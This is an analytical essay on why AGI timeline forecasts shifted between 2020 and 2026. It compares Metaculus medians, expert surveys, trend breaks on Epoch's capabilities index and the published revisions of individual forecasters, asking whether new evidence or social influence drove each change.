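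The tournament results imply a prediction that later forecasts can test. Superforecasters were more surprised than AI experts, so they should have changed their AGI timelines more if both groups thought the results equally relevant to AGI. People who already had short timelines because they expected this kind of progress should have changed theirs least.

### Measuring surprise against a trend

Most releases have no such forecasts. One substitute is to measure how far a model departed from the trend before it. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index, which makes this easy to calculate.

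Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, the top score rose from 126.2 to 130.0, or about 3 points a year. At that rate it should have risen by another 0.7 points over the next twelve weeks. Instead it rose by 6.6, to 136.6, with o1-mini, a smaller version of o1-preview that OpenAI released alongside it on 12 September 2024. Progress had been faster since February 2024, but extending that faster trend still gives an expected rise of only 2.6 points.

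GPT-5, by contrast, raised the record by about as much as the trend predicted. From o1-mini to o3-pro in June 2025, the record had risen at 14.6 points a year, which implied another 2.3 points by GPT-5's release on 7 August, and GPT-5 added 2.5. A forecaster who had extrapolated this trend had no reason to change her mind in either direction, and anyone disappointed by GPT-5 must have expected progress to speed up.

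This method is limited because it measures breaks in the trend rather than what people expected. Epoch built the index afterwards, so nobody in 2024 was looking at these numbers. The scores are also uncertain by a few points, which matters little for o1-mini but a lot for Claude Fable 5, which beat the previous record by only 0.8 points.

### Why following a release proves little

Major releases are so common that any shortening of forecasts would usually come soon after one by chance. That timing is therefore weak support for the claim that evidence moved timelines, though people often cite it.

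On 17 dates between 29 February 2024 and 9 June 2026, a company released a model that set a new record on Epoch's index. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* puts the median stay at the top at about seven weeks. The 30-day periods after each release cover 457 of the 831 days between the first and last dates, or 55%, counting overlapping days once. Including the release days raises this to 57%. A forecaster who changed her mind on randomly chosen days would therefore do so within 30 days after a record release more often than not.

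The exact list of records barely affects the percentage, which depends much more on the length of the window. In an older Epoch AI table, Claude Fable 5 falls just short of GPT-5.5 Pro, and ending the count with GPT-5.5 Pro in April gives 54%.

| Days allowed after each record | Share of the period covered |
|---|---|
| 14 | 27% |
| 30 | 55% |
| 60 | 87% |

Suppose evidence-driven shifts always come within 30 days after a record, while other shifts come at random and have a 55% chance of falling inside one of those windows. Seeing one shift inside a window then multiplies the odds that evidence caused it by 1/0.55, or about 1.8, which would move someone from even odds to a probability of about 65%. Ten shifts would be more informative, but even if all ten came at random and independently, eight or more would fall inside a window about one time in ten.

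The test has also become weaker over time. From 18 November 2025 to 9 June 2026, the 30-day windows covered 69% of the days, counting only records on one index. If papers, new measurements and ordinary releases also counted, the windows would cover almost every day. A person who shortened their timeline on 21 November 2026 could have been responding to METR's report on the 5th, Claude Fable 5.2 on the 9th, Gemini 4 Carbon on the 10th, GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th or METR's update on the 20th. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists several other releases.

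### A stricter test

A better test begins with a short list of events, chosen before anyone looks at how forecasts moved. The events should have surprised people, judging by earlier forecasts or a break in the trend. The preview of o1 and the Olympiad gold qualify. GPT-5 also belongs on the list, as a case where forecasts should not have changed.

The list should also state which way each event ought to move forecasts, and the tester should decide this before looking at what forecasters did, to avoid picking whichever reading fits. The direction can be hard to decide. Many people took METR's March 2025 paper to mean that AGI would arrive within five years. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argues that it provided little evidence about AGI, except against the most aggressive forecasts. If that's right, someone expecting AGI in 2027 should have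 pushed their forecast later after reading it. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, thought METR's graph rested on a flawed premise, in which case it should have changed forecasts very little.

The next step is to compare the weeks after each event with ordinary weeks. Suppose a group's median forecast has been moving two months earlier every 30 days. If it also moves two months earlier in the 30 days after GPT-4's release, the existing trend accounts for the whole shift. Only movement beyond that trend counts as a response to GPT-4. Economists use the same logic to test whether news moved a share price.

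Only 62 days between 18 November 2025 and 9 June 2026 were ordinary, meaning they fell outside the 30-day windows. This is another reason to keep the list short and include only large surprises.

Without a list, it's easy to find an explanation afterwards. In *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, a commenter noticed that the site's AGI date seemed to stop rising and start falling around December 2021, which was too early for Chinchilla, PaLM or Gato to explain. Other commenters replied that the data were too noisy to identify the month. They also suggested that the cause was chain-of-thought prompting, a way of getting models to reason in steps that was attracting notice at about that time. That may well be correct, but researchers were publishing so much that someone could have proposed a plausible cause for any month that winter.

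Finally, the right window depends on who made the forecast. For most Metaculus users, GPT-4's window opens on 14 March 2023. For an OpenAI employee who had access to the model, it opens in August 2022. If that employee's forecast changed only in March 2023, the model's capabilities probably didn't cause the change.

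## Metaculus medians and surveys compared with model releases

Metaculus originally titled the weak question as one about AGI and did not open the harder question until 23 August 2020. Any "AGI" figure from before that day therefore comes from the weak question, as do several later ones.

The table lists the two separately. The figures from February 2025 onward come from stored copies of Metaculus pages. People read most of the earlier figures off the site's chart, sometimes a year or more later, so those could easily be off by some months.

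| Date of the reading | Weak question | Harder question | Notable evidence since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | Not yet open | |
| August to November 2020 | 2032 | | GPT-3 |
| October 2021 | 2047 | | More scaling results, but no GPT-4 |
| Around March 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 | Chain-of-thought prompting |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 | | Chinchilla, PaLM |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | Gato |
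| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | ChatGPT, GPT-4 |
| December 2024 | | November 2031 | o1, perhaps o3's results |
| 22 February 2025 | | April 2030 | o3's results, if not already counted |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | July 2032 | METR's task-length paper, GPT-5 |
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | |
| 15 March 2026 | | September 2032 | Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 |
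| 26 October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | Claude Fable 5 |

### GPT-3 and the drift back

Metaculus's median forecast for weak AGI was 2050 in early 2020, according to The Decoder. By August it had fallen to 2032, and it was still there in November. GPT-3 came out in May, which gave anyone it surprised a reason to shorten their timeline. But only about 20 people had forecast in early 2020, so the median could have fallen eighteen years because forecasters changed their minds or because a few more people joined. GPT-3 is the best candidate for the cause, but I don't think the record supports a firmer conclusion.

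80,000 Hours quotes a figure of "about fifty years away in 2020", which fits only the harder Metaculus question. The median for the weaker question was never more than about thirty years away that year. In the autumn of 2020, a reader could have found two Metaculus dates labelled AGI that were roughly four decades apart.

The weak median then moved later, from 2032 in November 2020 to 2047 by October 2021. Both figures come from a commenter on Leong's *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Forecasts on the harder question also moved later throughout 2021.

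This episode fits the evidence worst. A LessWrong commenter remembered 2021 as a year with "tons of important DL [deep learning] research demonstrating the scaling hypothesis". That research should have made the forecast dates earlier, if it affected them at all. The passage of time explains at most about a year of the fifteen-year shift.

The commenter under Leong's post wondered whether forecasters had been waiting for GPT-4 and took its absence as bad news. The absence of a release can be evidence, but it would have to be strong evidence to lower the chance of AGI by 2032 from, say, 50% to 30%. That is a fall in the odds from 1:1 to 3:7, so a year without GPT-4 would need to be more than twice as likely if AGI was coming after 2032 as if it was coming before. One company's release schedule seems unlikely to be evidence that strong, especially when other researchers were publishing encouraging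 results. It is at least as likely that new forecasters with later dates moved the median, since the number of forecasters had grown from 20 to 284 by March 2022.

If the median could move fifteen years later without much reason, it could also move earlier for as little reason, so we should be more careful in interpreting the changes that followed.

### The fall of 2022

On 12 April 2022, Leong reported that the Metaculus median for weak AGI had fallen by six years, to 2036. He called it "a massive update" and guessed that forecasters were reacting to recent papers. Chinchilla and PaLM had come out in the previous few weeks.

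The disagreement about when the fall began comes from the discussion of the harder question in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*. The commenter who placed the turn around December 2021 saw an upside-down V in the chart, and suggested that fitting two straight lines with one break would make the turn even clearer. Someone else read the same chart as a single steep drop in early 2022 followed by a nearly flat, noisy stretch. The objection to naming a month was that some forecasts from early 2022 gave *later* dates than some from late 2021, and there shouldn't be many of those if the turn was sharp.

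The weak question provides a partial check, and it slightly favours the view that the shortening started early. Its median was 2047 in October 2021 and about 2042 or 2043 just before the April drop. It had moved four or five years earlier, over a period that was mostly before Chinchilla or PaLM existed. However, the commenter chose October 2021 because the median was so high then, and a noisy number usually falls after a peak. I wouldn't base a theory about secret knowledge or chain-of-thought prompting on that change.

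The drop in April is easier to trace. A commenter on a LessWrong post about short timelines noted that the median had fallen from 2043 to 2039 within a week, when 298 people had forecast. It was 2036 by 12 April. On 19 April a blogger found a date of November 2032 but didn't say which question he was reading, and 2032 would have been surprisingly early for the harder one at the time.

About 18 people, whether new or returning forecasters, could have caused the start of this shift, when the median moved from 2043 to 2039 in a week. Forecasters entered almost 18 predictions that week, and Metaculus weights recent forecasts so heavily that the newest 17 of 298 make up about 41% of the total weight.

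New forecasters joined afterwards. A commenter under Leong's post counted about 60 in a few days, an increase of roughly a fifth, and suspected "a flood of attention" caused by the papers, by panic on LessWrong, and by the popular blog Slate Star Codex passing it on. The commenter allowed that the newcomers might have read the papers and thought hard about them, or might have been following the crowd on a question where nobody had money at stake and a short timeline could signal membership of the group.

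There is some evidence that people became alarmed that month before they had analyzed the question. *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, came from someone who could tell that others were worried but not whether they were thinking of twenty years, five or two. Neither the poster nor the equally worried people they had talked to had looked into it themselves. People in that position would have had little to rely on except the Metaculus median and each other's opinions.

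By contrast, a LessWrong user with a low opinion of the whole exercise recalled mocking a five-year shortening on 18 April as a response to evidence "that didn't move me at all". Someone who already expected such results should not update on them. The same user claimed some credit for having implied that the Metaculus timeline would soon shorten again. Another user replied that most Metaculus forecasters would also have predicted a five-year drop at some point in the next three years. That was a safe prediction, given how far the forecast had already swung.

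The strongest evidence against the panic theory is that the medians kept getting earlier after April. If forecasters had panicked that month, one would expect them to calm down over the summer and the medians to move partway back. On 31 October 2022, according to Hadshar's record, the median was 2028 for the weak AGI question and 2040 for the harder one. This evidence isn't decisive, because the number of forecasters also kept growing, and a steady supply of newcomers with short timelines would have produced the same pattern.

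PaLM and Chinchilla are relevant to several of the weak AGI question's tests, such as working out what a pronoun refers to, but they are almost no evidence about assembling a model car, which the harder question requires. Yet between spring and October the harder question's median fell by about seventeen years and the weak question's by about fourteen. Forecasters may have been revising a general feeling about AI without looking closely at the criteria. On the forums at the time, some people doubted that forecasters had read the criteria, while others said that regular Metaculus users were used to doing so. This explanation looks weaker in proportional terms, because the wait for weak AGI shrank by about 70%, from twenty years to under six, while the wait for the harder version shrank by half.

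My best guess is that a few attentive people responded to real evidence in early April, the forums amplified it, and the newcomers mostly agreed with them. We would need the individual forecasts to say how much each contributed.

### ChatGPT and GPT-4

ChatGPT, which people often credit for the 2022 fall in the medians, didn't come out until 30 November. The Decoder, writing after GPT-4's release, reported that the weak median fell by about seventeen years in a single year, and the harder median by about twenty-six. It attributed this to recent advances, "especially in language models", and mentioned GPT-4.

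Hadshar's October readings split that year in two.

| | Weak question | Harder question |
|---|---|---|
| Fall between spring and 31 October 2022 | About 14 years | About 17 years |
| Fall between 31 October 2022 and spring 2023 | About 2 to 3 years | About 8 to 9 years |
| Share of the fall that came before ChatGPT | More than four fifths | About two thirds |

Most of the drop in Metaculus AGI timelines happened before ChatGPT was released. This supports the view that forecasters were following research rather than headlines, and counts against the view that ChatGPT's release caused the drop.

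After October, the median on the harder question fell by eight or nine years, and the case that evidence drove the drop is stronger than it was in April. GPT-4 was a large jump, and tournament forecasts collected that autumn show that skilled forecasters hadn't expected language models to do so well on tests. No dated reading falls between ChatGPT and GPT-4, so we can't separate the effect of ChatGPT, which mostly brought attention, from that of GPT-4, which mostly brought new capability. By then 747 people had forecast on the weak question, over twice as many as the previous April.

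The readings from that spring also show how rough these numbers are. On 24 March 2023, *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* gave a little over two years for weak AGI and about ten for the harder version, or roughly mid-2025 and 2033. The Decoder's figures were about half a year later for weak AGI and more than a year earlier for the harder version. Rounding may account for some of the difference, but when sources differ this much, a one-year move on the harder question is hardly worth explaining.

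### The trend that had AGI arriving in October 2025

In the LessWrong version of that discussion, someone drew a straight line through the whole history of forecasts on the harder question. The predicted date was getting earlier by 5.5 years for each year that passed. If that trend continued, forecasters on 9 October 2025 would predict that AGI would arrive that same day.

This did not happen. Three weeks after the date given, Anthony's page showed a median of June 2033 for the harder question, more than seven and a half years away.

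The line's problems were visible from the start. Downloading the data again had already changed the slope from 6.5 years to 5.5 and moved the meeting point by four months. Worse, the line's slope and end point imply a value of about 2040 for March 2023, when the published median was around 2032. The line averaged over a rise in 2021 and a steep drop in 2022 without describing either accurately.

Another commenter asked for a fit that used only forecasts from 2022 on. This line had the median falling by 16 years per calendar year and put it at about 2033 in March 2023, close to the actual median. It fitted better than the earlier line but gave a less plausible forecast, that AGI would arrive on 31 October 2023. One participant remarked that the choice of model can determine the conclusion in advance.

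The Metaculus median for the harder question stopped falling after spring 2023. By the end of October 2025, it had moved from October 2031 to June 2033, or twenty months later in about thirty-one months. Passing time alone could produce a shift of that size. The end of the fall suggests that forecasters had not mostly been copying each other. If each shortening had prompted the next, one might expect the fall to have continued for a while.

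Two and a half years of rapid AI progress therefore left the Metaculus median roughly where it would have been with no news. This can be rational if forecasters had already expected progress to be that fast, but many of them may instead have stopped paying attention. Comparing only the end points also misses some movement in both directions.

### From December 2024 to October 2026

80,000 Hours reported that the December 2024 forecast gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2031. An undated copy of *When will the first general AI system be devised*, from when 1,421 people had forecast, matches these figures, with a 25% chance by June 2027 and a 50% chance by 29 November 2031.

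By 22 February 2025 the median on the same question was April 2030, twenty months sooner than in the earlier copy. o3's test results from December 2024 are the obvious evidence from around that time, and they were good enough to make a move of this size plausible. But the earlier copy is undated and may have been saved after those results came out. Also, 78 more people had forecast by February, and if they were all among the most recent forecasters, they held up to two thirds of the weight in the median.

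The median for the harder question then moved later during 2025, reaching July 2032 in early August and June 2033 by the end of October. In March 2026 Longterm Wiki still listed it as September 2032. The question list Metaculus showed on 26 October 2026 put it at 8 November 2030, with the middle half of the distribution running from March 2028 to October 2036.

The median on the harder question moved twenty-two months earlier in a little over seven months, the largest drop since GPT-4, at least among the dated copies. This happened during the period for which Todd found nearly all forecasts too slow, so the direction is right. There are only two readings, with many releases between them, so I can't say which evidence caused the drop. The October copy was made ten days before METR's report on Anthropic, so it can't include any reaction to that report.

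The median for the weak AGI question moved little by comparison. It was 19 April 2027 in August 2025, 17 October 2027 two months later, and 3 September 2027 in October 2026. Oddly, the lower quartile in the latest copy is 23 September 2026, more than a month before the copy was made. This means forecasters collectively gave a 25% chance that weak AGI had already arrived.

Some forecasters may well believe that a qualifying system has already been described. The question resolves to the date when developers first described a system that passes, so the judges could decide in 2027 that one had qualified in 2026. The rest of that 25% presumably comes from stale forecasts. If we treat all of it as stale and rule out dates before 26 October, the median moves to about the 64th percentile of the published distribution, which falls in the second half of 2028 if we interpolate between the quartiles.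 Stale forecasts alone could therefore make the published median about a year too early.

The two AGI medians are also hard to reconcile with a third. Metaculus asks how many months will pass between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI, and the October 2026 median is 28.1. But the gap between the weak and harder AGI medians is 38 months. Taken literally, these forecasts put superintelligence ten months before a system that can pass the harder tests. In an older copy of Anthony's page, the corresponding figures were 42 and 57 months. The mismatch could be defended on the grounds that the difference between two medians needn't equal the median difference, that only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, or that a superintelligence might fail the harder question's model-car assembly test. I suspect the simpler explanation is that many people answer one question without looking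 at the others.

We have a little evidence on how good these forecasters are at AI questions generally. Vasco Grilo, commenting on the forum version of the March 2023 discussion, looked up their Brier scores. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability someone gave and what happened (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better, and always answering 50% earns 0.25. A year before resolution, Metaculus community predictions scored 0.145 on questions of all kinds but 0.254 on AI questions, no better than always answering 50%, though the AI score rests on only 13 questions. A second forecast that Metaculus computes, which isn't the published median, scored 0.107 on the same kind of question, which suggests that some forecasters had useful information.

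### What AI researchers expected

AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group close to the safety community, surveys researchers who are mostly outside it. It emails people who have published at leading AI conferences and asks, among other things, when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Because the survey is by invitation, it avoids the main problem with Metaculus as a sample, which is that people can join because a forum post alarmed them.

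| Survey | Fieldwork | Respondents | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2016 | 352 | 2061 | |
| Second | 12 June to 3 August 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| Third | October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives the 2022 fieldwork dates, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* gives the number of respondents in 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) puts the 2023 survey's date for all tasks thirteen years earlier than the previous survey's, which implies a 2022 figure of 2060. Reports of a further survey in December 2024 give 2042.

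Between 2016 and the summer of 2022, the researchers' date moved by one year. (A separate survey in 2019, which reworded many of the questions, also got 2060.) Even allowing for the six years that had passed, the researchers had moved far less than Metaculus forecasters. The 2022 survey went out after Chinchilla, PaLM and Gato, in the same months that the median on the harder Metaculus question was falling from 2057 to 2040. The researchers, who wrote papers on such models or were colleagues of people who did, apparently saw no reason to change their minds about AGI.

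That casts some doubt on the idea that the spring papers clearly justified an update of a decade or more. Either Metaculus forecasters noticed something that most researchers missed, or they overreacted.

Later developments favour the forecasters. In the fourteen months between the second and third surveys, ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out and the researchers' date moved thirteen years earlier. If the 2042 figure is right, it moved another five years earlier in the next fourteen months, while the median for the harder Metaculus question hardly changed. The researchers seem to have updated more slowly and then started catching up with the forecasters. This doesn't prove that the forecasters were right about AGI, but it does mean they weren't the only ones shortening their timelines.

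The thirteen-year shift could come from asking different people. AI Impacts kept the questions nearly identical in 2023, but it widened the sample from two conferences to six venues, and each survey reached a largely new set of authors. One reason to think the shift is real is that the waits for all tasks and for all occupations both shrank by a bit more than a third. The wait for all tasks went from about 38 years to 24, and the wait for all occupations from 142 years to 93.

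I am still wary of the dates themselves. The median forecasts were 2047 for machines beating people at every task and 2116 for machines doing every job, which makes little sense because a job is a bundle of tasks. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the two questions and suggests replacing the median year with the statement that experts see a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The combined forecast therefore gives only about a 20% chance by 2047, the year that newspapers quoted as the researchers' even-odds date for human-level AI. The shift between surveys is more trustworthy than the dates from either one, because any flaws in the questions were present both times.

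The parallel shift therefore rules out the explanation that timelines shortened only because members of a small community copied each other. Almost three thousand researchers, most of whom had no stake in the views held on LessWrong, shifted their forecasts in the same direction at about the time that the median for the harder Metaculus question was moving earlier through the 2030s. Publicity could still have influenced both groups, since researchers also read the news.

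Answers to the narrower questions suggest that publicity did influence researchers' forecasts. In 2022, they expected AI to be able to write simple Python code in about 2027. In October 2023, they expected it in 2025, although chatbots could arguably do it already. Many of them evidently weren't following language models closely, even seven months after GPT-4's release. Specialists in other areas of AI may have first learned what these systems could do from the publicity around ChatGPT, in which case revising their forecasts because of it was late but not irrational.

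## What individual forecasters changed, and the reasons they gave

A few forecasters have published both their AGI dates and their explanations over several years, so readers can classify their revisions one at a time. A group's median can't show why any one person changed their forecast.

A full record of each revision includes the date, the old and new medians, the milestone, the reason the forecaster gave, and whether they gave it at the time or recalled it later. The reasons can then be sorted into four categories: public evidence, arguments or models (including corrections of wrong inputs), private evidence, and the influence of other people. The last category covers forecasters who moved toward someone else's date or the mood of a group without an argument for the change.

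The "other people" category needs a rule, because most people learn arguments from somebody. If a forecaster moves toward 2027 just because a colleague says "2027", the reason counts as other people, but if the colleague's explanation changes the forecaster's mind, it counts as an argument. A revision with several kinds of reasons counts once under each kind.

### Eli Lifland, 2021 to December 2024

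Lifland's history is the easiest to classify because he commented on each of his entries in the AI Futures Project's list of past forecasts. His forecasts from 2021 and 2022 are for transformative AI, and the later ones are for AGI.

| Revision | Median | Reason he gave | Kind | When he gave it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | 2060 to 2050 | He and other forecasters had badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU | Evidence | At the time |
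| January 2024 | 2050 to 2038 | Probably faster progress than expected, such as GPT-4, and perhaps further thought about Ajeya Cotra's update | Evidence, argument | Recalled |
| Mid-2024 | 2038 to 2035 | At least partly, time spent around people with shorter timelines | Other people | Recalled |
| December 2024 | 2035 to 2032 | Early versions of a timelines model gave earlier dates than he expected, and AI scored higher than he would have guessed on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills | Model, evidence | Recalled |

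The July 2022 revision is a good example of responding to evidence. He noted that month that models had beaten forecasts, including his own, on two standard tests. He was also inclined to resist his peers' views, and in 2021 had discounted short timelines because he thought people who go into AI safety are biased or selected toward them.

The largest revision, of twelve years, is much harder to interpret because Lifland says he forgets exactly why he made it. He made it between July 2022 and January 2024, so GPT-4 is a sensible guess, but the same guess would fit anyone who changed their mind in that period.

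Lifland doesn't name the people who influenced him in mid-2024, but he was working on what became *AI 2027* at the time. AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an interview on a podcast about AI risk, describes the team. Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo, whose median was 2027. Lifland's own median started 11 years later than Kokotajlo's and moved 3 years closer. Someone who considered Kokotajlo an equally well-informed peer might have moved halfway, to 2032 or 2033. So if Kokotajlo was the main influence, Lifland deferred to him only modestly, if at all. Colleagues also exchange arguments, and Lifland may have remembered the people who influenced him better than the arguments they made.

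### Daniel Kokotajlo, 2018 to January 2025

Kokotajlo's median moved further than Lifland's, and the reasons are mostly missing. The AI Futures Project lists his median as about 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by November 2020, 2029 in August 2021, and 2027 from December 2022, after he had joined OpenAI. It gives a source or quotation for most of these estimates but doesn't explain any of the changes.

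The most important change is Kokotajlo's drop from 2050 to 2030 within a single year. Part of it could reflect his switch of milestone to the "point of no return", roughly the moment after which it is too late to change how AI turns out, which could come well before AGI. The term was also vague. Cotra, a professional forecaster of AI, said in 2022 that she wasn't sure what it referred to. But Kokotajlo later recalled that his median AI timeline in August 2021 was about 2029. Unless his view moved a lot in the nine months between the two forecasts, he must have expected the two milestones to be close together, and most of the drop was a real change of view.

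The size of the change is clearer in probabilities. In early 2020 he gave a 40% chance by 2040. That implies 20% by 2030 if he spread it evenly over the twenty years, or about 23% if he assumed a constant hazard rate. By November he gave 50% by 2030. His odds therefore rose from between 1:4 and 1:3.4 to 1:1, so whatever changed his mind must have been 3.4 to 4 times as likely if the milestone arrives by 2030 as if it doesn't. He must also have thought it no more than about 45% likely beforehand, because of the limit on how far a result can move a forecast.

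GPT-3, released in May 2020, could meet both conditions. So could an argument such as Cotra's long draft report on AI timelines, which she posted that September. One forum commenter remembers a 2022 talk in which Kokotajlo argued for ten-year timelines and said he was building on her work. Private evidence is less likely, because Kokotajlo's jobs before OpenAI, according to his LessWrong profile, were at AI Impacts and the Center on Long-Term Risk, research groups that don't train large models.

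Kokotajlo's reasons for choosing 2027 are better documented. Lifland told AXRP that when they began the scenario, Kokotajlo felt AI was already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps, and that developers mainly had to train it for those. This explains why someone would choose 2027 but not why Kokotajlo changed his mind in 2020, so anyone coding these reasons should record the two separately.

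### Ajeya Cotra's model and her 2022 update

Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, forecast transformative AI, which she defined in AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) as software with as much impact as the industrial revolution. In practice, it would make the economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five.

Her 2020 report, known as "biological anchors", estimated when somebody could afford to train such software. It used the amount of computation in a human brain as a guide to how large the model would need to be. In simplified form, the computation needed for training is

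*C* = *F* × *H* × *D*.

*F* is the computation the model uses per "subjective second", the amount of thinking a person does in a second. *H* is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds the model needs to get one useful piece of feedback. *D* is the number of such pieces it needs, which Cotra estimated from the model's size using scaling laws. Cotra then projected how fast better algorithms would reduce the computation required, how fast computing would get cheaper, and how much developers would be willing to spend. The forecast came from estimating when that spending would buy enough computation.

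In 2020 this gave her a median of about 2050 and a 15% chance by 2036. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median to 2040 and raised the chance by 2036 to 35%. She listed her reasons for moving earlier roughly in order of importance, and the first seven rows below follow her order.

| Reason | Direction | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| AI that automates most AI research would quickly lead to everything else, so it needn't first be able to do nearly every remote job | Earlier | Argument |
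| Such AI may not need to learn new skills efficiently, so training on short tasks could be enough | Earlier | Argument |
| The model should give explicit weight to scaling language models up to about the size of a brain | Earlier | Model |
| Profitable AI attracts investment and speeds up research, which a fixed trend ignores | Earlier | Model |
| Deep learning kept improving with scale | Earlier | Observation |
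| Progress on some benchmarks was faster than forecasters had predicted | Earlier | Observation |
| A dollar bought nearly ten times as much computing in 2020 as she had assumed | Earlier | Corrected input |
| Chinchilla suggested that a model of a given size needs more data | Later | Observation |
| Companies had been slower than she expected to commercialise language models | Later | Observation |

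Cotra's four most important reasons for moving her timelines earlier were all changes in her arguments or model. Some of her observations supported earlier dates and others supported later ones. She said the changes came largely from thinking and talking to people, more than from events. Her forecast, one of the most influential in the community, is therefore an exception to the strong claim that every shift in timelines followed new capability evidence.

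An argument can substantially change the output of a model like this without any new data. The shortest horizons in Cotra's original report averaged about 32 subjective seconds, compared with about one second for a language model. Replacing 32 with 1 halves the training requirement five times. Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years, so this change has the same effect as twelve and a half years of falling prices.

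Lifland and Cotra published their updates within weeks of each other and cited much the same surprise about benchmark results. It was Lifland's main reason for moving his forecast by ten years, but it came sixth on Cotra's list of reasons. She hadn't been following individual capabilities closely and said she would have deferred to superforecasters about them, so she was surprised mainly because the superforecasters had been wrong.

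Chinchilla's more efficient way of training models could push a forecast in either direction. Metaculus's forecast dates moved earlier just after the paper came out, but Cotra moved hers slightly later because of it. Her method set the size of the model by reference to the brain, so needing more data for a model that size raised the compute required to train it. A commenter objected that the old way of training still worked, so finding a better one could only bring AGI closer. Someone else replied that the finding raises the compute needed if you require a certain number of parameters, but lowers it if you require a certain level of performance.

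The median date spread more widely than the reasoning behind it. Stein-Perlman (2022) announced the update on the Effective Altruism Forum the day it came out, under the title *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. A reader asked him to add the word "median" and the 15% chance by 2030 to the title, so that nobody would think they were safe until 2040. He had removed "median" because the title was too long for the front page.

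### Did social pressure shape her model?

In 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander compared the model with what had happened, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* He found that Cotra had been close on spending and the price of computing but badly wrong about algorithms, which she had assumed would improve by about 30% a year and which improved by 200%. Over five years, the first rate multiplies what a given amount of computing power can do by almost four, and the second multiplies it by 243. Cotra had warned in the report that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Her 2022 update moved in the right direction, but she didn't simply raise this rate, and she didn't find her largest mistake.

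Some people suspect that the problem went beyond one bad estimate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for more than two decades, argued in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025) that Open Philanthropy reached its timelines by invalid means and that those beliefs then controlled its funding. He thinks the organisation underestimated how hard it is to keep funders and friends from influencing one's timelines. He posted the accusation so that people could contradict it.

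A commenter under the Astral Codex Ten post made a more specific version of the charge. He suggested that if Cotra had used the right figure for algorithms, she would have adjusted something else until the answer sounded reasonable, though he didn't accuse her of deliberate deceit. She later updated in the same direction as the community's mood, although she attributed the change mostly to thinking and talking.

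Alexander replied that she had little room to adjust the figure for algorithms, since only one study of algorithmic progress existed at the time, and that her date would still have been much too late if she had rounded its result up instead of down. The commenter answered that the 2022 update listed several other changes that would have shortened the original forecast. He conceded that the theory is "worryingly difficult to properly falsify".

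Social pressure could have influenced Cotra's update, because her model had several inputs that a reasonable person could have set differently. But her move to shorter timelines is weak evidence that it did. AI was improving faster than forecasters expected, so someone who ignored her friends entirely should also have shortened her timelines. Most of the people she might have been following hadn't yet seen ChatGPT, which came out four months after her update.

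The best evidence of social influence is Cotra's own account from 2022. She said she had an incentive to update slowly, because a big change would make her earlier forecast look unreasonable. But she also said that most of her friends had short timelines, and that over two years she had constantly heard that hers were too long and almost never that they were too short. She spent most of her time imagining worlds where AI progressed quickly. She didn't claim to know how much each of these pressures had affected her.

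Others who replied to Yudkowsky questioned how bad Cotra's 2020 forecast was. One argued that medians exaggerate disagreements. If AGI arrives by 2036, someone who gave it a 60% chance will have done four times as well as Cotra, who gave it 15%. In information theory that is a two-bit advantage, which is real but not overwhelming. Another noted that if AGI takes longer, Cotra will look better than her critics. So far events have favoured the critics. In March 2026 Cotra published a post called "I underestimated AI capabilities (again)", according to Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time* (2026).

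### Alex Irpan, 2015 to January 2024

Irpan, a machine-learning researcher who has worked on robotics, defines AGI as AI that matches or beats people at 95% or more of economically valuable work. He has published three full sets of dates for its arrival. In the latest (Irpan 2024), he went through his 2020 post and marked what he had and hadn't predicted.

| Chance of AGI | 2015 forecast | August 2020 forecast | January 2024 forecast |
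|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2045 | 2035 | 2028 |
| 50% | 2050 | 2045 | 2045 |
| 90% | 2070 | 2070 | 2070 |

Irpan's median didn't change between 2020 and 2024, but his chance of AGI by 2035 rose from 10% to 25%, which triples the odds. Cotra calculated that her own odds for 2036 had risen by a factor of 3.05, so by this measure the two changed their minds by about the same amount. In July 2022, Lifland raised his chance of AGI by 2036 from a little over 10% to 20%, which multiplied his odds by at most 2.25.

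Irpan's reasons follow the rule that only surprises should change a forecast. In 2020 he had already taken seriously the idea that scaling might be enough for AGI, so scaling's later success didn't move his median. He was surprised by how much companies could get out of training models to predict the next word. He had thought it would be very hard to give such a model anything like intent, but OpenAI then found that a model with 1.3 billion parameters, fine-tuned on examples of instructions, did better than an untuned one with 175 billion.

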